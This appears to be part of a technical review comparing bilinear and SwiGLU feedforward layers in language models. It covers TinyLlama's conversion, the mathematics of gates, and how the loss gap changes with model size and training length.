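Pearce and colleagues converted TinyLlama-1.1B, which had been pretrained on 3 trillion tokens. The conversion changes the function of its 22 feedforward layers, which contain about 760 million of its 1.1 billion weights. On a single A40 GPU, they lowered β linearly from 1 to 0 over 120 million tokens of FineWeb, then trained for another 280 million tokens. They fine-tuned a control model in the same way but kept β at 1.

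The converted model's final loss was about 0.05 nats above the control's, which makes its perplexity about 5% higher. The difference was still shrinking when training stopped. It is probably real, even though there was only one run of each kind, because both runs started from the same weights and 0.05 nats is several times the seed-to-seed variation that other researchers have measured in small models.

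The control is needed because TinyLlama was pretrained on a mixture of RedPajama and StarCoder, not on FineWeb. Fine-tuning any version of the model on FineWeb lowers its loss on FineWeb, whether or not the conversion harms the model. The losses in *Weight-based Decomposition* show how misleading a comparison with the original model would be.

| Model | FineWeb tokens | Training loss | Validation loss | Validation loss minus control's |
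|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original TinyLlama | none | – | 2.559 | 0.265 |
| Bilinear | 105 million | 2.310 | 2.450 | 0.156 |
| Bilinear | 500 million | 2.222 | 2.354 | 0.060 |
| Control (SwiGLU) | 105 million | 2.199 | 2.294 | 0 |

The control improved on the original model by 0.265 nats just by adapting to FineWeb. The bilinear model improved by only 0.205 nats, with about five times as much data.

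The workshop control is imperfect because it received fewer tokens than the longer bilinear run. *Weight-based Decomposition* reports that the control's loss had levelled off after 105 million tokens, so more training would probably have changed the 0.060 difference only a little. In the later experiment, both models received 400 million tokens, and the difference was similar, at about 0.05. The training losses in the table differ by only 0.023, but validation loss better measures how well a model predicts new text.

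The workshop version also makes the stronger claim that the converted model reaches the loss expected from a bilinear model pretrained from scratch, but its reported losses don't support this. If a bilinear TinyLlama trained from scratch had a loss 0.012 nats higher than SwiGLU's, as in Shazeer's long runs, its loss after fine-tuning on FineWeb would be about 2.306. The converted model's loss was 2.354. The later version drops the claim and says that a better schedule and longer training would probably narrow the difference.

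The learning rate may also have limited the model's performance. In the workshop runs it was fixed at 0.000003, 200 times lower than the peak rate Pearce and colleagues used to train bilinear models on FineWeb from scratch. Such a low rate protects what the model learned in pretraining, but it also slows the adjustment to a new activation. *Weight-based Decomposition* doesn't compare learning rates.

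### Why 0.05 is not the cost of a bilinear architecture

Conversion measures how well a model pretrained with SwiGLU has adjusted to bilinear layers, whereas training from scratch measures how well a model can do with bilinear layers throughout. TinyLlama had 400 million tokens to adjust, about 0.013% of the 3 trillion it was pretrained on. The 0.05 gap therefore includes any adjustment the model hadn't yet made, as well as any lasting disadvantage of bilinear layers.

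Incomplete training could easily account for most of the gap between the bilinear model and the control. In the workshop runs, the bilinear model's validation loss fell by 0.096 nats between 105 and 500 million tokens, or about 0.043 per doubling of the data. At that rate, it would reach the control's 2.294 after about 1.3 billion tokens, which is less than 0.05% of the pretraining data. Progress would almost certainly slow before then, and two points are a poor basis for a forecast, but it wouldn't take much more training to reduce the difference to the size of the gaps in the from-scratch experiments.

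Conversion can also give a better model than training from scratch. In *Stochastic activations*, Lomeli, Douze and colleagues (2025) wanted models with ReLU gates because the gates' many zeros reduce the computation needed to generate text. They trained some models with ReLU throughout. In others, they chose at random between Swish and ReLU for negative gate values for most of training, then used only ReLU for the last 5%.

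| Gate during training | Validation loss, 1.5 billion parameters | Validation loss, 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Swish throughout | 2.122 | 1.974 |
| ReLU throughout | 2.161 | 2.043 |
| Random mixture, then ReLU | 2.138–2.148 | 1.992–2.002 |

The models in the second and third rows have the same final architecture and the same amount of training, yet the converted ones did better at both sizes. One explanation is that ReLU passes no gradient for negative gate values, so a model learns more easily if it has Swish for part of the training. A bilinear layer doesn't have that problem, so it may not benefit from Swish in the same way. Replacing Swish with z/2 is also a bigger change than replacing it with ReLU. At gate values of 2 and −2, ReLU differs from Swish by 0.238 and z/2 differs by 0.762. Further from zero, ReLU gets closer to Swish while z/2 gets further away.

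*AFA-LoRA* (2025) provides some further evidence that a temporary activation can help. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a pair of small matrices alongside its frozen weights. Putting an activation between the two matrices and gradually fading it to a linear function narrowed the performance gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning. By analogy, someone could pretrain a model with SwiGLU and lower β to zero near the end. The result might beat a model that was bilinear from the start, though TinyLlama's brief conversion doesn't test this.

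### Model size and the conversion result

Pearce and colleagues report a difference of 0.016 nats at 30 million parameters, where both models were trained from scratch on TinyStories, and 0.05 at 1.1 billion, where a pretrained model was converted in a short training run. Because the training methods differ, these two results don't show whether bilinear layers fall further behind as models grow. In the workshop runs, the difference fell from 0.156 nats at 105 million tokens to 0.060 with further training, at the same model size. The earlier figure is about ten times the TinyStories difference, and still longer training might have brought the difference down to the TinyStories level or below.

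The ReLU results also show that the disadvantage of training from scratch can grow with model size without the disadvantage of conversion growing too. Between 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, the first rose from 0.039 to 0.069 nats, while the second stayed at roughly 0.02. For bilinear layers, *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant* has the from-scratch comparison closest in size, at about 500 million parameters, and found almost no gap to SwiGLU. Measuring how size affects conversion would require converting several models of different sizes, using the same fraction of each model's pretraining data and tuning the learning rate for each.

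### Later and related conversions

No published follow-up seems to convert a whole SwiGLU language model to bilinear layers and report its loss. The closest attempts replace Swish with another function, usually to reduce the compute needed to run the model or to allow computation on private data.

Replacing Swish with ReLU works well. *ReLU Strikes Back* (2023) made this change in Llama and found that fine-tuning restored performance very quickly. *Turbo Sparse* (2024) replaced SwiGLU with a layer that applies ReLU to both projections, and continued pretraining for 150 billion tokens, 375 times as many as TinyLlama received in Pearce and colleagues' experiment.

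Quadratic replacements are closer to bilinear layers. They are useful in secure multi-party computation, in which several computers process data together without revealing it to one another, because additions and multiplications are relatively fast there, but the comparisons needed for most activation functions are slow.

*Taming Llama* (2026), a personal blog post, describes replacing the activations in part of a Llama 2 model with quadratic polynomials. The model's weights had been rounded to 4 bits, which made it harder to train. The original model scored 75.0% on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The first attempt used randomly initialized polynomials in some layers and ordinary fine-tuning, and the score fell to 24.6%, about what guessing would give. The author then replaced the activations in 8 layers, chose better starting values for the polynomials, and trained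 the model to imitate a full-precision copy of Llama 2, which raised the score to 71.2%.

With 16 layers replaced, half of the network, the score first fell to 28.1% because the gradients exploded. A quadratic's slope grows with its input, so large values can reinforce one another from layer to layer. Limiting gradient size and reweighting the training objectives raised the score to 67.4%. These layers probably weren't bilinear, because a quadratic function of the gate multiplied by the other projection is cubic in the input. The post also gives only one score per setting. Still, training the converted model to imitate the original is a promising idea for bilinear conversion, since Pearce and colleagues trained only on text.

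In *MPC-Minimized Secure LLM Inference* (2024), a model with a quadratic approximation to its activation solved 31.7% of HumanEval programming problems, compared with 61% for the baseline, while ReLU worked very well. A fixed quadratic activation isn't the same as a bilinear layer, so TinyLlama may not have suffered such a drop, but Pearce and colleagues report only its loss. *Weight-based Decomposition* also warns that conversion may change a model's knowledge and internal circuits unpredictably. An analysis of the converted model's weights therefore may not apply to the original SwiGLU model.

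## What the activation function adds

TinyLlama needed extra training after its activation function was removed, but models trained without one from the start usually finish within 0.02 nats of SwiGLU models. This small gap is less surprising given that one part of SwiGLU's formula is itself a bilinear layer.

### The bilinear layer inside SwiGLU

For a single hidden unit, let a = w·x be the gate value and b = v·x the other projection. A bilinear unit gives ab, and a SwiGLU unit gives ab·sigmoid(a). Near zero, sigmoid(a) = 1/2 + a/4 − a³/48 + …, so:

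SwiGLU unit: ab/2 + a²b/4 − a⁴b/48 + …

The leading term of the series is half a bilinear unit. The accuracy of this approximation depends on the gate value a. The second term is a quarter of the first at a = 0.5 and equal to it at a = 2. The series diverges when a exceeds about 3.14.

An exact version holds for every gate value. Shi and Fu (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation*, write Swish(z) as z/2 + (z/2)·tanh(z/2), which splits the unit in two:

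SwiGLU unit: ab/2 + (ab/2)·tanh(a/2)

Replacing x with −x flips the signs of both a and b, so the first part stays the same and the second changes sign. The unchanged part of a SwiGLU layer's output is therefore exactly half the output of a bilinear layer with the same weights, and the activation contributes the rest.

A SwiGLU unit behaves roughly like half a bilinear unit when the gate value is close to zero. When the gate value is far from zero, the sigmoid is close to 1 or 0, so the unit behaves like a full bilinear unit if the gate value is positive and outputs almost nothing if it is negative. If gate values were normally distributed around zero and independent of b, the bilinear part would supply about 86% of the unit's mean squared output at a standard deviation of 0.5, and about 70% at a standard deviation of 1. Real gate values have heavier tails. In the 30-million-parameter SwiGLU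 models of *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?*, 5% of gate values exceeded 0.88, and these accounted for 55% of the units' total squared output.

A bilinear unit outputs zero only when one of its projections is exactly zero, so it can't stay near zero across a whole range of inputs. SwiGLU's activation function lets its units do this, which may be part of why the activation helps. But this ability alone isn't enough, since ReGLU units have it too and ReGLU doesn't reliably beat bilinear layers.

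### Negating and doubling the input

The table shows the same unit for four inputs. The second row negates the first input, and the last two rows double the first two inputs.

| a | b | Bilinear unit | SwiGLU unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 5.28 |
| −2 | −3 | 6 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 6 | 24 | 23.57 |
| −4 | −6 | 24 | 0.43 |

Without biases, a bilinear layer gives x and −x the same output, and doubling the input always quadruples the output. The output matrix W₂ preserves both properties because it only takes weighted sums of the units. A SwiGLU unit can give x and −x different outputs, and the effect of doubling depends on the input. If the gate value before the activation is 2 for x, and therefore −2 for −x, doubling x multiplies the unit's output by about 4.5, while doubling −x multiplies it by about 0.6.

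Doubling the input to a bilinear layer without biases quadruples its output, but this matters little in a transformer because of normalization. Normalization usually preserves the sign, however, so a single layer still can't distinguish x from −x.

The problem only arises when the whole input changes sign. If one feature changes sign and another doesn't, their product changes sign, and the layer can use this. In a hand-picked example from Pearce and colleagues' six-layer TinyStories model, one output feature responds when a negation word such as "not" coincides with a feature for negative sentiment, and neither input has much effect by itself. A feature for positive sentiment contributes with the opposite sign.

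If n is negation and s is sentiment, the layer has to compute the product ns, which it can build from two squares: 4ns = (n + s)² − (n − s)². We would therefore expect one large positive eigenvalue and one large negative one, and the model's were 0.62 and −0.66. An approximation built from the two matching eigenvectors had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's activation. So a bilinear layer can compute something close to a logical "and" without an activation function.

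### How the rest of the transformer compensates

The residual connection passes the input's sign on to later layers. Suppose each feedforward layer squares a single number x, so its block returns x + x². The first block turns 0.5 into 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75, and −0.5 into −0.5 + 0.25 = −0.25. The second layer squares these to get 0.5625 and 0.0625, so it responds differently to the two original inputs even though the first layer didn't. The output of the second block is x + 2x² + 2x³ + x⁴, which includes the odd power x³.

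Depth also raises the degree of the polynomial. Each bilinear layer can at most double it, so L layers can reach degree 2^L, or 4,096 for 12 layers, ignoring attention and normalization. The network therefore isn't limited to quadratics, though a 12-layer network has far too few weights to represent every polynomial of degree 4,096.

Biases fix the sign problem within a single layer. If we add p to one projection and q to the other, the unit computes:

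(a + p)(b + q) = ab + qa + pb + pq

The two middle terms are linear in the input, and the last is constant. With p = q = 1, the unit in the table gives 3 × 4 = 12 for the first input and (−1) × (−2) = 2 for its negation.

Pearce and colleagues found that leaving biases out of their language models did no harm, but one image task needed them. The task was to detect whether a picture resembled either a particular handwritten digit or that digit's photographic negative. A squared projection is large in both cases, which suits the task, but the model also needs a threshold for how close a match must be. Without biases, it used quadratic patterns in the data that generalized poorly. They report that even with biases, training often fails to make good use of the extra terms.

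Language models may work without explicit biases because other parts of the network can have the same effect. If one direction in a layer's input has nearly the same value for every token, the weights on that direction act as biases. Some normalization layers also add a learned offset, which acts as a bias too. Pearce and colleagues didn't test whether this is why their models worked without biases.

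### Better-conditioned training

Lyu and colleagues' conditioning argument is about training speed, not what a layer can compute. It starts from the neural tangent kernel, the matrix of dot products between the gradients of the model's output on different training examples. This matrix describes how a training step on one example affects the output on another.

In a very wide network with a squared-error loss, the error along an eigenvector of this matrix shrinks by a factor of 1 − ηλ at each step, where λ is the eigenvalue and η the learning rate. The largest eigenvalue limits the learning rate, and the smallest determines how long the slowest direction takes to converge. Their ratio is the condition number κ. In the worst case, the loss falls by a fraction 1/κ per step, so cutting the loss to a tenth takes about 229 steps if κ is 100 and about 22 if κ is 10.

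Adding a gate to a ReLU layer multiplies the matrix entry for each pair of examples by about xᵢ·xⱼ/d, where xᵢ and xⱼ are the two inputs and d is the input width. This factor is close to 0 for unrelated examples and close to 1 for an example paired with itself, so training on one example interferes less with the others. Lyu and colleagues show that, for random inputs, the matrix's condition number falls by a factor proportional to d.

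They derive this for ReLU and ReGLU, but their general formula also covers a gate without an activation. Without one, the matrix entries are proportional to (xᵢ·xⱼ)², which is again small for unrelated examples. Under this theory, bilinear layers should therefore share most of the benefit, which is consistent with their lead over GELU and ReLU in T5.

A bilinear layer can only learn weights on products of two inputs, and there are d(d + 1)/2 of these, or 295,296 when d is 768. With more training examples than that, some eigenvalues in the same calculation are zero, and a single bilinear layer can't reduce the error in those directions. A ReLU or Swish gate removes this limit. The limit applies to a single layer, and a deep network can avoid it.

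Lyu and colleagues didn't test bilinear layers. They compared ReLU with ReGLU, GELU with GEGLU, and SiLU with SwiGLU. They also measured lower condition numbers after adding gates to GPT-2 and to ViT, an image model.

The theory also predicts that ungated layers learn faster at first but gated layers later overtake them. The T5 results only partly fit this prediction. Between the short and full runs, the bilinear layer's lead over GELU grew in all three settings, but its lead over ReLU shrank in two of them. Conditioning mainly explains why multiplying two projections helps, and explains much less about why SwiGLU has a slightly lower loss than a bilinear layer.

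### Broken symmetries

An activation also reduces the number of ways a layer's weights can change without affecting its output. A bilinear unit gives the same output if we swap w and v, or multiply w by 10 and divide v by 10. Breslow (2026), in *Gated MLPs as Symmetry-Broken Rank-1 Bilinear Attention*, points out that putting an activation σ on the gate breaks the first symmetry. Swapping would leave the output unchanged only if σ(a)b = σ(b)a for all a and b. This requires σ(a)/a to be constant, so σ would have to be linear. Swish and GELU break the scaling symmetry too, but ReLU doesn't, because ReLU(10a) = 10·ReLU(a).

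Breslow suggests that this may help explain why gated layers work well, but offers it as an interpretation and trained no models. The T5 results give the idea little support. The sigmoid GLU breaks both symmetries, yet bilinear layers beat it in both studies. ReGLU breaks the swap symmetry but beat the bilinear layer in only one of three full-length comparisons. It also isn't obvious why the swap should matter, since every feedforward layer already gives the same output if we reorder its hidden units.

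The scaling symmetry is a more plausible source of trouble, because two sets of weights that compute the same function can train differently. SwiGLU still has one such symmetry, between V and W₂. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) tested its effect by rescaling these weights and training the models for 30,000 steps on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. In a 48-layer model with 63 million parameters, one rescaling left a perplexity gap of 34.78 points between standard training and an alternative method called SAGGS+P. This was a single run of an unusually deep and narrow model, so ordinary models are probably much less sensitive.

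A bilinear layer has a second scale to balance, between W and V, so its results may depend more on the initial weights.

### Outliers from quadratic growth

*PowLU* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) concerns a disadvantage that SwiGLU shares with bilinear layers. When both projections are large and positive, SwiGLU's output is close to their product, so it grows quadratically. The resulting outliers can destabilize training, especially with 8-bit numbers, which cover a narrow range.

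Their replacement, PowLU, leaves the gate unchanged for negative values and uses this function for positive ones:

PowLU gate: a^(m/(√a + 1)) · sigmoid(a), with m = 3

A gate value of 10 becomes about 5.3 and a value of 100 becomes about 3.5, whereas Swish leaves both almost unchanged. The gate's output never exceeds about 5.3, so for large inputs the unit's output grows only in proportion to the other projection.

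Limiting the growth hardly changed the loss. In a model with 47 million active parameters, the loss after 29.8 billion tokens was 1.912 with PowLU and 1.910 with SwiGLU. The two scaling curves almost overlapped from 26 million to 368 million active parameters. In a model with 124 billion total parameters, PowLU scored higher on 12 of 17 benchmarks, mostly by small margins.

The stability results are harder to interpret. In 8-bit training, a SwiGLU model's loss began to spike after about 76,200 steps, while the PowLU run's loss stayed smooth. But Jiang and colleagues switched to PowLU partway through training, and SwiGLU was also stable in 16-bit training.

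They didn't train a bilinear layer, but their argument applies even more strongly to one. If both projections are −10, a SwiGLU unit outputs about 0.005 and a bilinear unit outputs 100. With the same weights, and projections equally likely to be positive or negative, a bilinear layer would produce very large values about twice as often. It might therefore need clipping or higher precision in a large 8-bit run. Large models can use activations that grow quadratically, as Nemotron-3 does with squared ReLU, but nobody has published a test of bilinear layers in a large 8-bit run.

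Outliers don't explain the gap measured in small models either. Those runs were stable, and PowLU's nearly unchanged loss suggests that a gate's behavior at large values has little effect on perplexity.

### How much does the gate's shape matter?

*Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* tested a more drastic change. Its gate, MemGLU, is c₀·tanh(a)/cosh(a), which peaks at a = 0.88 and then falls back toward zero. A very large gate input therefore turns the unit off, whereas in SwiGLU it turns the unit fully on. Negative inputs give the same curve with the sign flipped.

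The paper reports training runs for both gates with three seeds at each of two sizes. Each pair of runs started from the same weights and used the same data order. The constant c₀ made the two gates' initial outputs equally large on average.

| Parameters | SwiGLU loss | MemGLU loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 million | 5.7267 | 5.7203 | −0.111% |
| 30 million | 3.5540 | 3.5583 | +0.122% |

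MemGLU was better in all three pairs at the smaller size and worse in all three at the larger one. The differences are only 0.006 and 0.004 nats, and with three seeds either could be due to chance.

The paper trained no bilinear layer, but its result is relevant to the sign problem. MemGLU's gate changes sign with its input, as a bilinear gate does, so a MemGLU layer also gives x and −x the same output. If this were the main reason bilinear layers do worse than SwiGLU, MemGLU should have trailed SwiGLU by a similar amount. At 30 million parameters, its gap was about a quarter of the 0.016 nats that Pearce and colleagues found for bilinear layers at that size. The comparison is only suggestive because the two experiments used different setups, but the sign problem seems to account for only a small part of the bilinear layer's gap.

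A further run shows that the initial scale can affect such comparisons. At 9 million parameters, setting c₀ to 1 lowered MemGLU's loss by 0.024 nats, to 5.6967. W₂ could absorb this constant, so it affects how the layer trains but not what it can compute. The effect is twice as large as Shazeer's final gap between bilinear and SwiGLU layers, whose initial outputs also differ by a factor of about two. The 9-million-parameter models ended with a very high loss, so the effect might fade with more training.

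The activation function's shape matters much more when it is changed after training. Removing the positive tail from trained SwiGLU models raised their loss by 0.40 nats at 9 million parameters and 0.96 at 30 million, while capping the tail raised it by 0.03 and 0.12. A model trained with MemGLU from the start had almost no increase in loss, so the weights evidently adapt to whichever gate they train with. This is also why TinyLlama needed fine-tuning after its conversion.

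Some gate functions work poorly, as the sigmoid GLU did in T5. But Swish, GELU, PowLU and MemGLU reach similar losses even though they behave very differently at large values.

### When selection replaces the activation

Some recent layers drop the activation function and instead choose a few hidden units for each token. *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts* (Schug, 2026) introduced one called sgatlin. A gating network scores a very large pool of units and keeps the eight highest-scoring ones. The layer multiplies each chosen unit's score by a linear projection of the input, weights the unit's output vector by the result, and sums the weighted vectors.

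For a fixed choice of units, sgatlin multiplies two linear projections, as a bilinear layer does. But the choice depends on the input, so sgatlin is not a bilinear layer, and its outputs cannot each be described by a single matrix B. Negating the input reverses the order of the scores and selects different units, so sgatlin can also give different outputs for x and −x.

Schug compared sgatlin with GELU, SwiGLU and two mixture-of-experts layers, which run only a few of many small networks for each token. Sgatlin improved perplexity across models of several sizes trained at four compute budgets, from 10¹⁷ to 6 × 10¹⁸ operations. But it has many more weights for the same amount of arithmetic, and in the largest models each token used less than 0.1% of the feedforward weights. The comparison therefore doesn't show that linear units are better than SwiGLU units.

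A second experiment isolates the activation. Schug added one to the units of a 1.2-billion-parameter sgatlin model at the highest budget.

| Activation on the selected units | Test perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 18.19 |
| Swish | 20.64 |
| GELU | 20.84 |
| ReLU | 21.09 |

Adding Swish raised the loss by about 0.126 nats, roughly ten times as much as removing it from SwiGLU did in Shazeer's long runs. One likely reason is that selection already determines which units contribute. With only eight active units, an activation that suppresses negative values wastes a large share of them.

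In *UltraMemV2*, Huang, Bao and colleagues (2025) also removed an activation function, in models with up to 120 billion parameters, of which 2.5 billion are active for each token. Their memory layers select from millions of experts with one hidden unit each. They argue that the selection scores act like SwiGLU's activated gate, so a second activation, on the factor the scores multiply, would lose information. They don't report a comparison with and without that activation. Their ablation instead compares one-unit experts with stored vectors that don't depend on the input, and finds that the experts work better.

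The full UltraMemV2 model performs about as well as OLMoE, a strong mixture-of-experts model. With about 1 billion active parameters and a trillion training tokens, it reached an evaluation loss of 2.628, compared with 2.631 for OLMoE. But UltraMemV2's memory layers aren't bilinear either, because they also select units based on the input. Every block also keeps an ordinary feedforward layer with its activation. The result shows that a large model can include many units without activations, but it doesn't show that a model could work with neither activations nor selection.

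## Does the gap shrink or grow with scale?

Nobody seems to have trained bilinear and SwiGLU layers at several model sizes with one recipe and published the losses, which would settle the question. Most comparisons cover a single size. The six-layer TinyStories study included several sizes but reports losses for only one. Riggs also trained smaller models, in which his tensor variants did much worse, but he attributes this to settings tuned for ordinary attention. The T5 runs give some evidence about longer training, and experiments with other feedforward layers give indirect evidence about larger models.

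A layer that raises perplexity only slightly in a small model could still be a bad choice for a large one. In *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, Riggs doubts that anyone would deploy tensor networks as frontier models if they scaled much worse than ordinary networks, say 50% worse.

### The comparisons side by side

The table lists the experiments that trained bilinear and SwiGLU layers from scratch on language, with gaps and leads in nats. It leaves out the converted TinyLlama model, whose gap is partly due to the short conversion.

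| Experiment | Parameters | Training data | Task | Gap to SwiGLU | Lead over GELU | Runs per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 (2020), short | 220 million | 4.3 billion tokens, C4 | Fill in missing text | 0.016 | 0.023 | 4 |
| T5 (2020), full | 220 million | 34 billion tokens, C4 | Fill in missing text | 0.012 | 0.031 | 1 |
| T5 (2021), relative attention, short | 223 million | 4.3 billion tokens, C4 | Fill in missing text | 0.022 | 0.030 | 5 |
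| T5 (2021), relative attention, full | 223 million | 34 billion tokens, C4 | Fill in missing text | 0.009 | 0.040 | 1 |
| T5 (2021), learned positions, short | 223 million | 4.3 billion tokens, C4 | Fill in missing text | 0.012 | 0.040 | 5 |
| T5 (2021), learned positions, full | 223 million | 34 billion tokens, C4 | Fill in missing text | 0.010 | 0.047 | 1 |
| Six-layer decoder | 30 million | Probably 2 billion tokens, TinyStories | Next token | 0.016 | No GELU model | Not stated |
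| Four-layer decoder | Not stated | TinyStories | Next token | 0.002 | No GELU model | Not stated |
| Two-layer decoder | 0.28 million | 1 million bytes, TinyStories | Next character | 0.001 per character | No GELU model | 3 |
| Riggs's decoders | 500 million | FineWeb, until a loss of 3.0 | Next token | About 0 | No GELU model | 1 with each type of attention |

The gap is smaller in the larger models, but almost everything else changes along with size, so these results don't show whether scale is the cause. The gap is 0.016 nats at 30 million parameters, about 0.010 in the full T5 runs at 220 million, and close to zero in Riggs's models at 500 million. The 30-million-parameter models predict children's stories, T5 fills in missing parts of web text, and Riggs's models predict web text from left to right. T5 was also trained on about 156 input tokens per parameter in its full runs, while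 the 30-million-parameter models were probably trained on about 67. Settings were not tuned separately for each layer type in any of the experiments, and Riggs's codebase was tuned for a different baseline.

The T5 rows are a good reason not to trust such a trend. At one model size, and in nearly the same code, the gap ranges from 0.009 to 0.022 depending on training length and position encoding, a difference more than half as large as the spread across the whole table. The smallest models don't fit the trend either, since two of the three TinyStories experiments showed almost no gap.

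Comparing two model sizes within one study can be misleading too. In *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?*, the MemGLU gate narrowly beat SwiGLU at the smaller size and narrowly lost at the larger one. The two gates' training curves were almost indistinguishable at both sizes, yet extrapolating from these two results would predict a serious disadvantage for MemGLU in large models.

Jiang and colleagues' scaling experiment would be a good template for the missing study. They compared SwiGLU with PowLU in five mixture-of-experts models with 10 to 24 layers. As the models grew, the learning rate fell from 0.00156 to 0.00077 and the batch size rose from 128 to 640, but both gates used the same settings at each size. Someone could repeat this with a bilinear layer by changing one line of code, though a separate learning-rate search for each type of layer would make the result more convincing.

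Such a study would need repeated runs. If the gap halved from 0.016 nats in the smallest model to 0.008 in the largest, detecting the change at two standard errors would take about three runs of each layer type at each size, assuming a standard deviation between runs of 0.003 nats. With a standard deviation of 0.0082 nats, as in the 300-million-parameter runs described earlier, it would take about 17.

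### Longer training

Training length is easier to study than model size, because Shazeer and the later *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* both measured losses after 65,536 and 524,288 steps. In all three T5 settings, the bilinear layer's gap to SwiGLU narrowed with longer training, by an average of 0.006 nats, and its lead over GELU widened, by an average of 0.008 nats.

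The narrowing could easily be chance, because each full-length loss comes from a single run. The average change in the gap is about 1.2 standard errors if full runs vary as much as short ones, and about 2.3 if they vary less, with a standard deviation of 0.002.

Most of the change comes from the runs with relative attention, where the gap fell by 0.013 nats, compared with 0.004 and 0.002 nats in the other two settings. In the relative-attention runs, the bilinear layer improved by 0.007 to 0.013 nats compared with ReLU, GELU, ungated Swish, ReGLU, GEGLU and SwiGLU, but worsened compared with the sigmoid GLU and three ungated layers with high early losses. A lucky final run for the bilinear layer could plausibly explain why it improved by similar amounts against so many others.

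We would also expect the gap to narrow somewhat if differences shrink in proportion to the loss. As a share of SwiGLU's loss, the gap fell from 0.82% to 0.73% in Shazeer's runs and from 1.03% to 0.50% with relative attention. With learned positions, it stayed at 0.55%.

The bilinear layer's lead over GELU grew, but its lead did not grow over every ungated layer. Over the same steps, its lead over ReLU shrank by an average of 0.006 nats, and its lead over ungated Swish grew by 0.003. Averaged over the three ungated layers, the lead grew by 0.002. Longer training probably had little effect on how bilinear layers compare with ungated ones.

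These runs also stop early by current standards. The full T5 runs processed eight times as much data as the short ones, but they would need about 30 times more to reach the trillion tokens that Loshchilov and Ginsburg used for their largest model. A small trend between the short and full runs is therefore weak evidence about the gap at a trillion tokens.

### What the gap costs in data

A gap in nats doesn't directly tell a developer how much extra training would make up for it. Shazeer's two training lengths allow a rough estimate. Between them, the bilinear model's loss fell from 1.960 to 1.648, or 0.104 nats for each doubling of the steps. At that rate:

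Steps needed to close a gap of g nats = current steps × 2^(g/0.104)

For Shazeer's final gap of 0.012, the multiplier is 1.083, so the bilinear model would need about 8% more steps, or 2.9 billion more input tokens, to match SwiGLU.

The table compares such estimates with those implied by Loshchilov and Ginsburg's scaling law, which is consistent with their rule that a 1% difference in loss corresponds to 20–25% of pretraining.

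| Experiment | Gap | Gap as share of SwiGLU's loss | Extra steps, from the experiment itself | Extra compute, from the scaling law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 (2020) | 0.012 | 0.73% | 8% | 15% |
| T5 (2021), relative attention | 0.009 | 0.50% | 5–6% | 10% |
| T5 (2021), learned positions | 0.010 | 0.55% | 6% | 11% |
| TinyStories, 30 million parameters | 0.016 | 1.21% | 6% | 25% |

The last two columns disagree because they assume different slopes for the loss curve. At the end of Shazeer's bilinear run, the scaling law implies an improvement of about 0.06 nats per doubling of compute, while the interpolation assumes 0.104 nats per doubling of the steps. The interpolation's slope is too steep, because it averages over three doublings and the curve was flatter at the end than at the beginning. The scaling law may not describe a small model of fixed size, because it comes from much larger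 models that grew along with their training data.

The TinyStories figure of 6% is the only one measured rather than calculated. It implies a slope of about 0.18 nats per doubling, which is steeper than T5's average, probably because the learning rate was falling at the end of that run. The 6% and 8% figures therefore agree less closely than they seem to, and closing either gap probably takes more than they suggest.

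A fixed gap in loss takes more data to close where the loss curve is flatter. If doubling the data lowers the loss by 0.104 nats, a gap of 0.012 nats takes 8% more data to close. If doubling lowers it by 0.05 nats, the same gap takes 18% more, and at 0.02 nats it takes 52% more.

Loss falls more slowly with added compute in large, well-trained models, so closing the same gap takes a larger percentage increase in compute. Under Loshchilov and Ginsburg's law, closing a gap of 0.012 nats would take about 12% more compute at the loss of their smallest SwiGLU model and 16% more at the loss of their largest. For this percentage to stay constant, the gap would have to shrink in proportion to the loss, from 0.012 to about 0.009 nats.

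This changes what the T5 trend means. Each doubling of the steps could plausibly lower the loss by 20% less than the doubling before it, though the two T5 papers don't report this. If so, the extra data needed to close the gap would change as follows.

| Setting | After 65,536 steps | After 524,288 steps |
|---|---|---|
| T5 (2020) | 8% | 12% |
| T5 (2021), relative attention | 10% | 8% |
| T5 (2021), learned positions | 5% | 9% |

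In two of the three settings, the amount of extra data needed to make up for using bilinear layers rises even though the gap in nats falls. So even if the gap really is narrowing, longer training may not reduce this amount.

### SwiGLU against squared ReLU

Loshchilov and Ginsburg trained SwiGLU and squared ReLU layers at six sizes, up to 30 billion parameters. Their models are mixtures of experts that combine attention with Mamba-2, a recurrent layer. They did not include a bilinear layer, but theirs is the largest same-recipe comparison of SwiGLU and a layer with quadratic units.

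| Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | SwiGLU's lead in training loss | SwiGLU's lead in validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.21 billion | 88 billion | 0.0083 (0.42%) | 0.0061 (0.38%) |
| 2 billion | 0.37 billion | 140 billion | 0.0117 (0.63%) | 0.0095 (0.64%) |
| 4 billion | 0.61 billion | 215 billion | 0.0087 (0.50%) | 0.0069 (0.49%) |
| 7 billion | 0.91 billion | 310 billion | 0.0117 (0.69%) | 0.0086 (0.65%) |
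| 14 billion | 1.74 billion | 560 billion | 0.0146 (0.92%) | 0.0118 (0.94%) |
| 30 billion | 3.23 billion | 1,000 billion | 0.0146 (0.99%) | 0.0097 (0.82%) |

SwiGLU's lead grows with scale, though not smoothly. In training loss, the lead grows by about three quarters in nats and, because the loss itself gets smaller, more than doubles as a percentage. From the second-largest model to the largest, the lead in training loss doesn't grow in nats, and the lead in validation loss shrinks. The training set had about 500 billion unique tokens, so the largest model saw most of its data at least twice, which may have affected the validation results.

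The table gives one result for each layer at each size, so part of the unevenness is probably noise. Unequal tuning is unlikely to explain SwiGLU's lead, since Loshchilov and Ginsburg used squared ReLU in their main experiments, and any tuning bias should favor squared ReLU. But the training data grew about elevenfold along with the models, so these runs can't separate the effect of model size from the effect of longer training.

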